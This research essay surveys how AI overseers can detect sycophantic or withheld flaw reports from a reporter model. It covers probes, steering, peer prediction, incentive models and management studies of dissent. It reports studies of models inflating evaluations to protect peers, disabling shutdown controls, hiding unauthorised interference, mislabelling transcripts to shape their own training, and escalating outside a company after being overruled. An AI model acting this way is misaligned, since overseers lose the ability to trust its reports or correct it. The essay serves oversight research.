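These labels would count a sycophantic report that happens to be true as genuine agreement, so they don't quite match the distinction an overseer needs. A detector trained on them may recognise when a model agrees with something it has reason to think false, but miss a model that agrees with a true claim and would have agreed even if it were false.

Without steering, the models also almost never gave sycophantic answers to the filtered questions, so the researchers had to supply the sycophantic replies. The directions therefore come from models processing false agreement they didn't write. The steering results give some evidence that the same directions matter when a model writes its own answer.

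In the sycophancy data from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), the user makes a short factual claim about a person or place and the assistant agrees. The two conversations in each pair differ only in whether the claim is true, so a detector has to pick up the model's information about the claim. Detectors improved with model size on all six of the paper's tasks. On the plain true-or-false version of these claims, the error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 in a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 in one with 72 billion. This is encouraging for larger reporters, but only for facts they learned in training, whereas A has to work out from B's conversations whether B conceals failed tests.

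A detector could also do fairly well by detecting that a reply repeats the user's claim. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained detectors on Vennemeyer and colleagues' data using Llama-3.1-8B. The best one had an AUROC of 0.976 on new examples of the kinds it was trained on and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was not in its training data. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check how much of this performance was due to repetition.

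Genuine agreements made up 29% of the examples labelled as not sycophantic. A detector that responded only to repetition would rank sycophantic replies above the other 71% and tie on the 29%, for an AUROC of about 0.86. Repetition alone therefore can't explain the 0.976, but if the arithmetic examples had a similar mix, 0.879 is hardly better than what repetition alone would give.

### Components that carry the user's opinion

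In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried to find the parts of a model through which a stated opinion changes its answer. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, starting with 2,476 multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and engineering.

Each question had to pass four tests. The model had to answer correctly when nobody stated an opinion. It had to still choose the correct answer when the researchers swapped that answer's letter with the letter of each wrong option, and again when they swapped the texts and left the letters in place. These swaps removed questions on which the model had only memorised a letter. Finally, at least one wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", had to make the model prefer the wrong answer. In Llama, 32.8% of the questions that passed the first three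 tests also passed the fourth.

The researchers ran each remaining question with and without the opinion. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. If copying a head's output restored the correct answer, that head had carried some of the opinion's effect. In Llama, which has 1,024 heads, copying the outputs of four reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma, copying the outputs of ten reduced them to 18.6% and 23.0%.

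These heads act before the model has formed an answer. In Llama, the opinion starts to have an effect around layer 12 of 32, while the answer emerges only after layer 16. The opinion seems to influence which answer the model forms, rather than simply replacing one already formed. A flaw report produced this way might match what the reporter has concluded, so a test for lying could miss it.

Mostly the same heads were responsible when Chen and colleagues changed the form of the question or opinion. Eight of Llama's top ten stayed the same when the model had to write its own answer, when the user gave the opinion after the model had answered, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten were the same. Some of the others carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This difference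 in heads may partly explain Huang and Zhang's finding that a model's response to opinions does little to predict its response to bare challenges. Gemma changed its answer too rarely when challenged this way to be included in the "Are you sure?" comparison.

Seven of the ten strongest heads in the instruction-tuned Llama model were already among the ten strongest in Llama without post-training. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the instruction-tuned model's top ten. The overlap fits Sharma and colleagues' observation that some sycophancy exists before reinforcement learning begins.

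An overseer couldn't detect sycophancy just by checking whether such heads carry its opinion, since they might do so even when the reporter ignores it. The safety team would have to switch the heads off and see whether A's report changed. This is an internal version of the matched control, which is easier because the team only has to delete "We think B conceals failed tests" from the request. Switching off heads could be useful when the team's suspicion appears throughout months of project notes that A needs to read, but switching off a single head in Llama lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by up to 6%. Chen and colleagues also tested only factual questions with one stated opinion, and no model larger than nine billion parameters.

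### Steering a reporter away from agreement

The team might prefer to make A less agreeable instead of detecting when it has agreed too easily, but this can also suppress true reports. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B both sides of each topic in separate conversations, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model usually agreed with both sides.

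Buchan then steered the model along the difference between its activations before disagreeing and before agreeing. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, but agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14%. The two kinds of agreement had distinguishable activations, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Vennemeyer and colleagues got more selective results by computing a separate direction for each kind. A team that steers A would need to remeasure its hit and false-alarm rates, because a less agreeable reporter may just have a different criterion.

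### Reasoning that gives way

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may be able to read this reasoning without access to the model's activations. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, examined the reasoning of five models on questions about clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. They kept the questions each model had answered correctly, then had the user assert a wrong answer in one of five ways. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the model had conceded to the user in its reasoning and whether it had adopted the user's error in its final answer.

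Flatly stating the wrong answer was usually the most effective way to get a model to adopt it. When the statement came with the question, GPT-5.4-Mini adopted the wrong answer 79% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash, the most resistant model, 31%. Appeals to the user's authority or to what other people thought were generally less effective.

The models sometimes gave in to the user in their reasoning but not in their final answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this most often, in 3.3% of its replies when the pressure came with the question. If A did the same, its report could be correct even though its reasoning showed that the team's opinion had nearly changed it. But such cases were rare, and the opposite, sound reasoning followed by the user's wrong answer, made up at most 0.5% of any model's replies. GPT-5.4-Mini's reasoning showed no capitulation in about 99% of its correct answers, but in only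 about 1% of the answers that adopted the user's error.

Those figures would make clean reasoning excellent evidence of a genuine answer, but the judges had the correct answer and the model's earlier reasoning without pressure, so they could see what the user's claim had changed. The safety team could obtain A's reasoning without the cue by running a matched control, but it doesn't know whether B is flawed, so it may find it hard to recognise a capitulation that A presents as a closer look at the evidence. Reasoning length is little help, since Islam and colleagues found no consistent relationship between length and sycophantic answers.

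The researchers also tested whether the reasoning determined the answer. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with its own correct reasoning from the run without pressure, and left the user's claim in place. In the three models they could test, this restored the correct answer on 79.2% of the mathematical questions but only 31.4% of the pathology image questions.

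The mathematical problems needed several steps, while the pathology questions asked for a more direct yes or no. Even when sound reasoning was already written out, the models usually gave the user's wrong answer about the image. Judging whether one of B's replies conceals a failure may be more like judging an image than solving an equation. If so, good reasoning in A's report wouldn't guarantee that A's verdict depended on it.

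### Justifications that omit the cue

A short justification written after the verdict is even weaker evidence. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and to briefly explain each choice. They then labelled the texts with a supposed author or date and swapped the labels.

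GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950. With the labels reversed, it chose the first answer in only 42%, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted its choices by 18 points. Gemini favoured the stories attributed to humans over those attributed to language models by 22 points.

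None of the justifications mentioned a label. They cited clarity, fluency, completeness and similar qualities. Because the justifications left out the label whether or not it had swayed the verdict, its absence was no evidence that the verdict was unaffected.

The format may partly explain this. The models gave their verdict before the explanation, as in Jin and Chen's longest request, and had to keep the explanation brief. For the everyday questions, the instructions also told them to consider correctness and clarity, which gave them a reason not to mention dates. A label is also different from an overseer's opinion. But a typical flaw report has much the same form, with a verdict followed by reasons that sound relevant.

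A's reasoning is more informative when it admits to relying on the team's suspicion than when it doesn't mention the suspicion. If A writes "since the team suspects B, I will treat this reply as concealment", the team has good grounds to discount the report. If A only quotes suspicious passages, it may still have searched for them because of the suspicion, or chosen them after deciding to agree. The team can check whether the passages exist and support the claim, but this reveals little about why A made it.

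### Applying the detectors to flaw reports

None of these studies tests a detector of sycophancy on open-ended flaw reports, and results on factual questions may not carry over. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary model with versions given more or less sycophantic personas. After repeated pressure on factual questions, the most sycophantic persona was right 8.7% of the time and the ordinary model 59.6%. Yet when users said they liked their submitted work, both became more positive about it at similarly high rates. A model's firmness on facts therefore didn't predict its firmness in assessing work, which is the task closer to writing a flaw report.

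A detector can work on A's reports only if A has formed some view of whether B has the flaw. Vennemeyer and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, selected questions the models could answer, but A may never have noticed the evidence in B's conversations. An honest guess and a sycophantic one might then look alike in A's activations. The team could apply a similar filter by asking A about each test case many times without a cue and keeping the ones it consistently gets right. But the detector would then be untested on the difficult cases, where opinions tend to have the most influence.

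The labels would also have to record whether the report depended on the cue. Testers could collect these labels by running the six-condition test on A. If A's verdict follows the opinion, they would label the agreement as sycophantic even when the verdict is correct. Buchan's method, which checks whether a model agrees with both sides, works on the same principle and needs no answer key.

Long reports are also difficult to score. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured activations at the end of a one-sentence reply. When they measured two tokens earlier in Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.68 on arithmetic and from 1.00 to 0.56 on general claims. A flaw report may contain 20 claims, some genuine and some added to satisfy the team, so a detector would need to score each claim separately, at the right position.

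The detector would also have to work on flaws and wordings not seen in training. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception detectors scored perfectly on examples like their training data, but none exceeded 0.706 on role-play scenarios. The safety team could train a detector on reports about concealed test failures and flattery, then test it on reports about sabotage. The team should also compare the detector with a second AI model that reads only the text, because if that model does as well, there is no reason to inspect activations.

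Even a detector that passed these tests would make mistakes. In the late layers of Llama 3.3 70B, Vennemeyer and colleagues' method identified 92.5% of sycophantic agreements and wrongly flagged 5.8% of genuine ones. At those rates, if one in ten of A's agreements were sycophantic, about 64% of the flagged agreements would be sycophantic and the rest genuine. A team that discarded every flagged report would lose many genuine ones, so it would do better to use the flags to choose which reports to check by other means.

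All of this requires access to A's activations, which an auditor who uses a company's model through a paid service usually doesn't have. A detector of agreement would also miss false reports that have nothing to do with the overseer's opinion, such as those A has padded to look thorough.

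## What the reporter gains from reporting or keeping quiet

Detecting deference in model A doesn't remove its cause. If training rewarded reports that pleased people, A will tend to keep producing them until its developers change how reports are rewarded. A receives no reward when the safety team uses it, so the gains and losses below refer to reward during training, which makes the kinds of reply that receive it more common.

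### When reporting pays

The earlier rule for when a critic should report a suspected flaw assumed that someone checks every report. In practice many reports go unchecked, and an unchecked report can still earn approval. To illustrate, suppose that a report earns b if a check confirms it, loses f if a check refutes it, and earns a in approval if nobody checks it. The chance of a check is q, and silence earns nothing. A reporter that puts probability p on the flaw can expect to gain

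q × [p × b − (1 − p) × f] + (1 − q) × a

by reporting it. This is positive when

p > [f − a(1 − q)/q] / (b + f)

The table shows this threshold with b and f both set to 1. One overseer hopes for a finding and gives the reporter 0.5 in approval for an unchecked report. The other hopes for an all-clear, so it deducts 0.5 for an unchecked report.

| Share of reports checked | Threshold if the overseer hopes for a finding | Threshold if the overseer hopes for an all-clear |
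|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 25% | 75% |
| A third | 0% | 100% |

If an overseer checks only a third of reports, the reporter does best under the first overseer by reporting any flaw, however unlikely, and under the second by keeping quiet about any flaw that is less than certain.

The first overseer could raise the penalty for a refuted report. If it checks a fraction q of reports, a penalty of 1/q brings the threshold back to 50%. That penalty is 3 if the overseer checks a third of reports and 10 if it checks a tenth. But heavy penalties work badly when the checks are unreliable. Suppose the overseer checks a tenth of reports, sets the penalty at 10, and wrongly refutes 30% of the true reports it checks because the flaw is hard to reproduce. The threshold is then 71%, and the reporter keeps quiet about many flaws that are probably real.

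Leaving unchecked reports out of the reward is simpler. If a is zero, q drops out of the formula and the threshold is f / (b + f), however few reports the overseer checks. Developers can do this by training only on checked reports. They should choose at random which reports to check, because otherwise A learns nothing from training about the kinds of claim that nobody checks.

### Yes men

Approval can distort reports even when the person who gives it wants the truth. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast describes a firm that can judge a worker's investigation only by comparing his findings with his manager's own rough opinion. A worker who investigates carefully will agree with her more often than one who guesses, so the firm rewards agreement to make him work. But if he has some idea of what she thinks, he can earn the reward by reporting her opinion back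 to her.

Suppose half of all targets are flawed, the manager judges 80% of targets correctly, and the worker's own examination is right 90% of the time. The firm pays the worker whenever his report matches the manager's opinion. If he knows nothing about her opinion, he should report honestly, because when he finds a flaw, there is a 74% chance that she also thinks the target is flawed. Now suppose he finds a flaw but overhears a remark suggesting that she thinks the target is sound, and such remarks match her opinion 80% of the time. Given everything he knows, the target is 81% likely to be flawed. But there is a 58% chance that the manager thinks it is sound, so he is more likely to be paid if he reports that it is sound.

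Paying more for agreement therefore increases both effort and conformity. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because the worker then has no reason to distort what he finds, although he also has less reason to work hard. The desire to conform is also likely to make firms centralise decisions, presumably because a manager learns little from reports that repeat her own view.

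When a model is trained on approval, raters often can't tell whether a reply is right, so they compare it with their own opinion, which the request may reveal. Agreeing can then raise the model's ratings even if the raters dislike flattery, just as Prendergast's worker can gain by agreeing with a manager who only wants good information.

Training a language model also differs from Prendergast's case in three ways. Prendergast's manager has her own opinion to compare with the worker's report, while a rater may form an opinion only after reading the reply, so training can reward a model for misleading the rater as well as for agreeing. The worker knows what he found and chooses to report something else. A language model can agree without making that choice, because training strengthens whatever habit earned approval, and the experiments of Chen and colleagues suggest that a user's opinion can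 affect which answer a model forms in the first place. Finally, a firm can stop paying for performance, but developers need some measure of a good reply to train on. Where they can, they should use one that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that the firm has to choose between effort and honesty, showing that an optimally designed "integrity contract" can secure both. One way this could work is for the worker to report both what he found and what he overheard. The firm uses the two reports to calculate how likely the manager is to see a flaw, and pays the worker according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example, honest answers give a forecast of 42%. If he falsely said he had found no flaw, the forecast would be 8%, which would earn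 him less on average.

This works only if the firm knows how reliable each source is. The arrangement also fails if the worker knows the manager's opinion for certain, because his own findings then don't help him predict it. A reporter that has just read "We think B conceals failed tests" is in much the same position.

### Rewards for valid exploits

A model in training can sometimes earn reward by cheating, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A proposal from an online AI safety forum would give the model extra reward for each valid exploit it reveals. Developers would instruct the model to look for exploits and to rate from 1 to 10 how far its strategy departs from what they intended, then fix the exploits it reveals. The reasoning is that training will favour high-scoring behaviour anyway, so developers should make it easy for training to produce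 a model that exploits the reward openly rather than one that does so without disclosing it.

This proposal suits programming tasks, because developers can run the exploit and see whether it earns reward it shouldn't. They can check nearly every claim, so q is close to 1. It suits chat assistants less well, as its originator concedes, because people can't easily tell whether a claimed exploit is real. A bonus for exploits that merely sound plausible would amount to approval for unchecked reports, and would reward the model for inventing exploits.

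*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, a related but more optimistic proposal, argues that confirming a well-written report should be easier than discovering the exploit, so even a smaller model could do it fairly reliably. Judges could also question a copy of the reporter about its claim. Reliable confirmation by a smaller model is plausible when the report includes something to run, but less so when the model has only the reporter's explanation.

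Testers can check some chat exploits with more work. If a model claims that raters prefer replies with invented citations, testers could write pairs of replies that differ only in whether the citations exist, then see which ones raters prefer. The raters don't have to recognise the exploit, because the testers know which citations are invented. But confirming an exploit doesn't fix it, and developers can't necessarily make raters stop liking sycophancy, even after a model has reported that raters reward it.

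A bonus for finding flaws also gives the reporter a reason to create them. If A helps build the targets it later examines, someone else should decide which flaws count towards its reward.

### Second opinions

When nobody can check A's report, the safety team might ask another model. If two reporters each have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent, then two reports of the same flaw have a combined likelihood ratio of 81. The second report is much weaker evidence when both reporters respond to the same cue.

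The sycophantic reporter in the earlier example echoes the overseer's expectation of a flaw half the time and otherwise examines the target properly. One report from it has a likelihood ratio of 1.7. Reports from two such reporters would have a combined ratio of 3.0 if they echoed the overseer independently, but only 1.8 if they always did so on the same occasions, so the second report would then add almost nothing.

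Peer prediction rewards honest reports without needing an answer key. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed it for people who rate things such as products and vendors. Each rater reports what they observed. The system uses that report to forecast what another rater will say, then scores the forecast against what the other rater said. The score comes from a proper scoring rule, under which nobody can expect to gain by giving a forecast they don't believe. Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can expect to gain by lying while all the others are honest.

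Peer prediction, which scores each report by how well it forecasts another reporter's, works better than rewarding agreement. Suppose one target in a hundred is flawed and each reporter is right 90% of the time. A reporter that sees a flaw should expect another to report one only 17% of the time, because most apparent flaws are mistakes. If it were rewarded only for agreeing, it should keep quiet. Peer prediction can still reward it for reporting the flaw, because seeing the flaw raised the chance of a second report from 11% to 17%.

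The guarantee depends on what the other reporters do. In an invented example, half of all targets are flawed, and each reporter's examination is right 90% of the time. A reporter that sees a flaw should expect an 82% chance that another honest reporter sees one too. The score is the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the other reporter's actual answer, so scores closer to zero are better.

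| This reporter | The other reporter | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what it saw | Reports what it saw | −0.47 |
| Reports the opposite | Reports what it saw | −1.44 |
| Says "flaw" because the overseer expects one | Does the same | −0.20 |
| Saw no flaw and says so | Says "flaw" because the overseer expects one | −1.71 |

If both reporters are copies of A and the request says "We suspect B", both may say "flaw" whatever B is like. They would then match every time and score better than two honest reporters would. A copy that honestly reports no flaw gets the worst score in the table. The copies can do this without communicating or planning, because the same training has given them the same response to the cue.

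The original method also requires knowing beforehand how common each observation is and how the raters' observations are related. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using a language model to estimate these probabilities for written reviews, but this depends on a strong assumption about the accuracy of the estimates.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to training language models. A small "expert" model estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer to consult. The score for the answer it consulted is

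score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

The researchers first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a seven-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than chance at recognising deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

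These results are impressive for a method that uses no correct answers, but three of the four models that supplied answers for the training experiment had no instruction to deceive. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover deception by one participant acting alone, not collusion. Subtracting the second term in the formula gives some protection against a shared cue. If the expert has read the request and expects every copy to say "flaw", it learns nothing when one copy does, so the score is zero. But an expert that doesn't anticipate the shared response will treat the copies' agreement as information.

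The safety team could weaken the shared influence by using a coin toss to choose which opinion to give each reporter. Echoing that opinion would then no longer help a copy match the others. Copies could still agree because they infer the same expectation from the same evidence or make the same honest mistake. Models from different developers may have fewer faults in common, but they can learn similar habits from similar data. The team would still need to check some reports against the facts.

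### Silence that protects the target

A reporter may also have a reason not to report. Suppose the overseer checks every report, b and f are still 1, and the reporter loses k each time it reports a flaw, because the report may harm the target. The threshold becomes (1 + k)/2. If k is 1, the reporter gains nothing by reporting even a certain flaw. Any learned reluctance to cause harm would have the same effect, whether or not it is an emotion.

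*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, describes behaviour that fits this pattern. The researchers placed models in a simulated company and gave them tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if they followed their instructions. In one task, the model scored 20 of the other model's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the passing mark. In another, it graded a year of financial losses for which the company's guidelines required a failing grade. The researchers told the model about its past dealings with the other model, which had been cooperative, mixed or hostile, but did not ask it to protect that model.

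Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes a study in which all eight models sometimes acted to protect another model. They inflated evaluations, interfered with shutdown controls, moved files against instructions, or behaved differently when they thought nobody was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, but that figure doesn't measure how often models falsify evaluations. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, which could make an inflated evaluation look careful. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. After an open refusal, the overseer at least knows that it has no evaluation.

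*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers warned AI agents could be reluctant to flag failures in other systems. The researchers don't know the cause, but their suggestions include role-playing, patterns learned from human writing, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models.

A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models. It confirmed that models protected their peers and generally did so more when the relationship had been good, but it didn't confirm the size of the effect. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their setup unchanged, so the model behind the service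 may have changed.

The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the human didn't differ significantly from protection of the AI. A general reluctance to harm a colleague is therefore a more likely explanation than loyalty among AI systems. A might also soften its report when a person's name is on the work.

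One objection to such experiments is that the wording of the prompt produces the behaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which models rarely schemed to preserve themselves once the prompt stopped stressing the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis. The prompts did make the consequence of a low score clear, which real audits may not do. Not every model responds this way. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* sorted the four models it tested into three profiles, one of which was full compliance with the shutdown task.

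If the problem is that A knows what will happen to B, the safety team should withhold that information when it asks A for its findings. The team can also check some of the targets that A clears and penalize A for any flaws it missed. If k is 1, checking a tenth of those targets with a penalty of 10 per missed flaw would lower the threshold from 100% to 67%. None of these experiments tested whether such a penalty works.

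### Labels chosen for their consequences

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's research blog, describes a more controlled test. The researchers gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to judge whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. Some of the refused work would have induced distress in AI systems, and the rest would have supported mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", even if refusing was the right thing to do.

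In the standard request, the judge learned that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of the behaviour they showed. In the reversed request, developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" this way instead. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so this is a matched control that varies a consequence instead of an opinion. Each judge made 90 judgements under each condition. The table gives the share of wrong labels for two of the judges.

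| Request | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the correct label discourages refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Reversed: the wrong label discourages refusals | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Standard, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The judges sometimes acknowledged the refusal in their written reasoning and then gave the training consequence as a reason to label it "compliant". The reversal is stronger evidence than the reasoning because it shows that changing the consequence changed the answer.

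Under the stricter definition, a refusal counted as non-compliance even when the reasons were ethical. This removed an ambiguity, since some judges had argued that Sonnet complied with a higher instruction from Anthropic. But fewer wrong labels didn't always mean more correct ones. Mythos Preview failed to give a usable label in 75.6% of cases under this definition, mostly because it refused to. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, the Claude judges mostly declined, and none gave the correct label. Some still gave the wrong one, up to 26.7% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. An option to decline is useful because the overseer can send declined cases to someone else, but it doesn't guarantee that judges label the remaining cases honestly.

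Models from other developers made far fewer errors under the standard request, with rates from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. Checking with one of these models would have exposed many of the false labels here, whereas a second Claude model would often have repeated them. These results don't show that the other models are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important and didn't search equally for subjects that might sway the others. The 90 judgements also covered only 18 transcripts, all with Claude as the target.

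The effect also appeared when a model carried out the whole audit before giving its label. Under the standard consequence, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its audits, Sonnet 4.6 seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 none. In one case, Opus 4.6 accurately described the target's refusal in its report and then labelled the target "compliant". When the researchers reversed the consequence, none of the 30 audits had a wrong label.

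In another case in the study, the reporter kept quiet about its own actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, had objected to an experiment it was supposed to run. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. In one of those 11, it reported a successful run, then admitted the interference when the project lead asked whether the summary had left out any changes. Specific questions like this may reveal what a general summary omits. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid any interference, in one run of 20. Gemini also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so its behaviour in real work could differ.

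A stake in the outcome can also make a reporter too insistent. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a legitimate concern about a misleading safety result. The company's leaders told it to drop the matter, but it eventually helped a hesitant employee raise the issue outside the company. Models rarely disclosed the issue themselves in this scenario, doing so in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models. In a fraud scenario from the same study, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped a user conceal a suspicious payment, sometimes refused, and sometimes warned the investors without permission. The researchers found all these scenarios by searching for failures, so the rates don't estimate how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

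### When the target answers back

A reporter can also find a flaw and then let the target talk it out of the finding. *Who Audits the Auditors?* tested this informally with 150 cases about purchasing, access permissions and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, one AI system defended a decision with evidence that fell slightly short of what the stated policy required. A second system, the auditor, gave a private verdict. In most versions of the test, the first system then replied and the auditor gave a final verdict.

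In about one case in eight, the auditor first called the decision suspicious or non-compliant, then accepted it after a reply that contained no new admissible evidence. The auditor often turned the missing evidence into a caveat. For example, it might accept a model for release on condition that someone disclosed the model's poor results for small businesses, although the auditor had first treated those results as an unresolved problem.

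When the first system couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly accepted none of 25 decisions. The sample is small, and if the true rate without a reply were also 12%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no errors. The auditor earned nothing by being lenient, so the payoff model doesn't explain the change. The experiment's author compares the result to a field study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors gave less reliable reports when the firms they inspected chose and paid them. In the AI experiment, the audited system couldn't pay the auditor and influenced it only by explaining itself.

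A reminder to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence lowered the rate from 12% to 4%. All the remaining failures concerned the disclosure of model weaknesses. The author also suggests a rule for changing a verdict. If the auditor objected that a requirement lacked support, it may accept the decision only after receiving evidence for that requirement, or after withdrawing the requirement and explaining why. The author admits this could be too rigid, because a good explanation sometimes shows that existing evidence means something different.

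Every case in the experiment lacked sufficient evidence, so the results can't show whether the reminder made auditors reject good explanations as well as bad ones. To test the rule on A, the safety team would need to include cases where B's explanation is correct and count how often A rejects it.

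## How managers seek dissent, and what carries over to AI

Managers also need criticism from people who may gain by agreeing with them, and researchers have spent decades studying how to get it. Only some of their findings help an overseer of AI systems, because several methods rely on fears and memories that a language model may not have.

### Why staff withhold criticism

Employees often know about a problem and don't tell their superiors. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, treat this as a feature of whole organisations, not just of timid individuals. A shorter account of their work, *Sounds of Silence*, describes how staff keep quiet because they believe that speaking up is risky and that it won't make any difference. Of the working MBA students they interviewed, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work.

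Managers encourage both beliefs. They tend to see criticism as less accurate and more threatening when it comes from a subordinate. A manager who dislikes bad news may ask only people who are likely to agree, show annoyance at anyone who disagrees, and mistake the silence for consensus.

Milliken and two colleagues later interviewed 40 employees about what they kept to themselves. According to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, the third most common reason for silence was the belief that raising an issue would change nothing.

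In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used interviews and surveys to identify rules about speaking up that employees take for granted. A reader's summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five: that the boss identifies with whatever you are criticising, that you need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem, that you shouldn't go over the boss's head, that you shouldn't embarrass the boss, and that speaking up has bad consequences. These beliefs helped explain silence that other factors didn't account for. People who hold them don't necessarily feel afraid. Speaking up seems risky to them "because it seems wrong or out of place", according to a passage from the study quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*.

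In 2025, testers told OpenAI that its GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off. This broke the rule about solid data, and the company released the update anyway. The testers were right, but staff who see this happen may keep their next vague worry to themselves.

### Real and assigned dissent

When all the staff seem to agree, a manager can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, whatever that person thinks of it. This is called assigned dissent, whereas authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. If the arguments were all that mattered, both kinds of dissent should have the same effect.

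*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to hold the position they had to argue, one known to hold the opposite position, and one whose opinion was unknown. The authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates, as measured by the quantity and quality of participants' solutions. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for their initial view.

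Surprisingly, even an advocate who believed the assigned position did worse, so the role itself apparently weakens the argument. Nemeth gives a reason in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She thinks people reconsider because they are facing someone who believes something different, not because of the information that person offers. She also thinks nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending.

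*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, tested 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. The researchers formed groups of three in which either everyone favoured the same alternative or one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how strongly each group preferred new information that supported its favourite. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, and the groups' confidence was an important part of the explanation.

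Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used a similar design to study why groups keep putting money into a losing course of action. Over several decisions, this tendency fell in three-person groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the assigned role made it easier for members to voice a disagreement they already had. The result doesn't show that these groups made better decisions, since a course that has lost money may still be the best available.

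### Dissent from someone who is wrong

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) separated dissenters who were right from dissenters who were wrong, which none of those three experiments did. It studied 135 groups of three students, each of which had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The researchers divided the information so that each member's share made the best candidate, C, look unattractive.

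| Candidate | Known to the group as a whole | Known to each member |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 good points, 3 bad | 3 good points, 3 bad |
| A, B and D | 4 good points, 6 bad each | 4 good points, 2 bad each |

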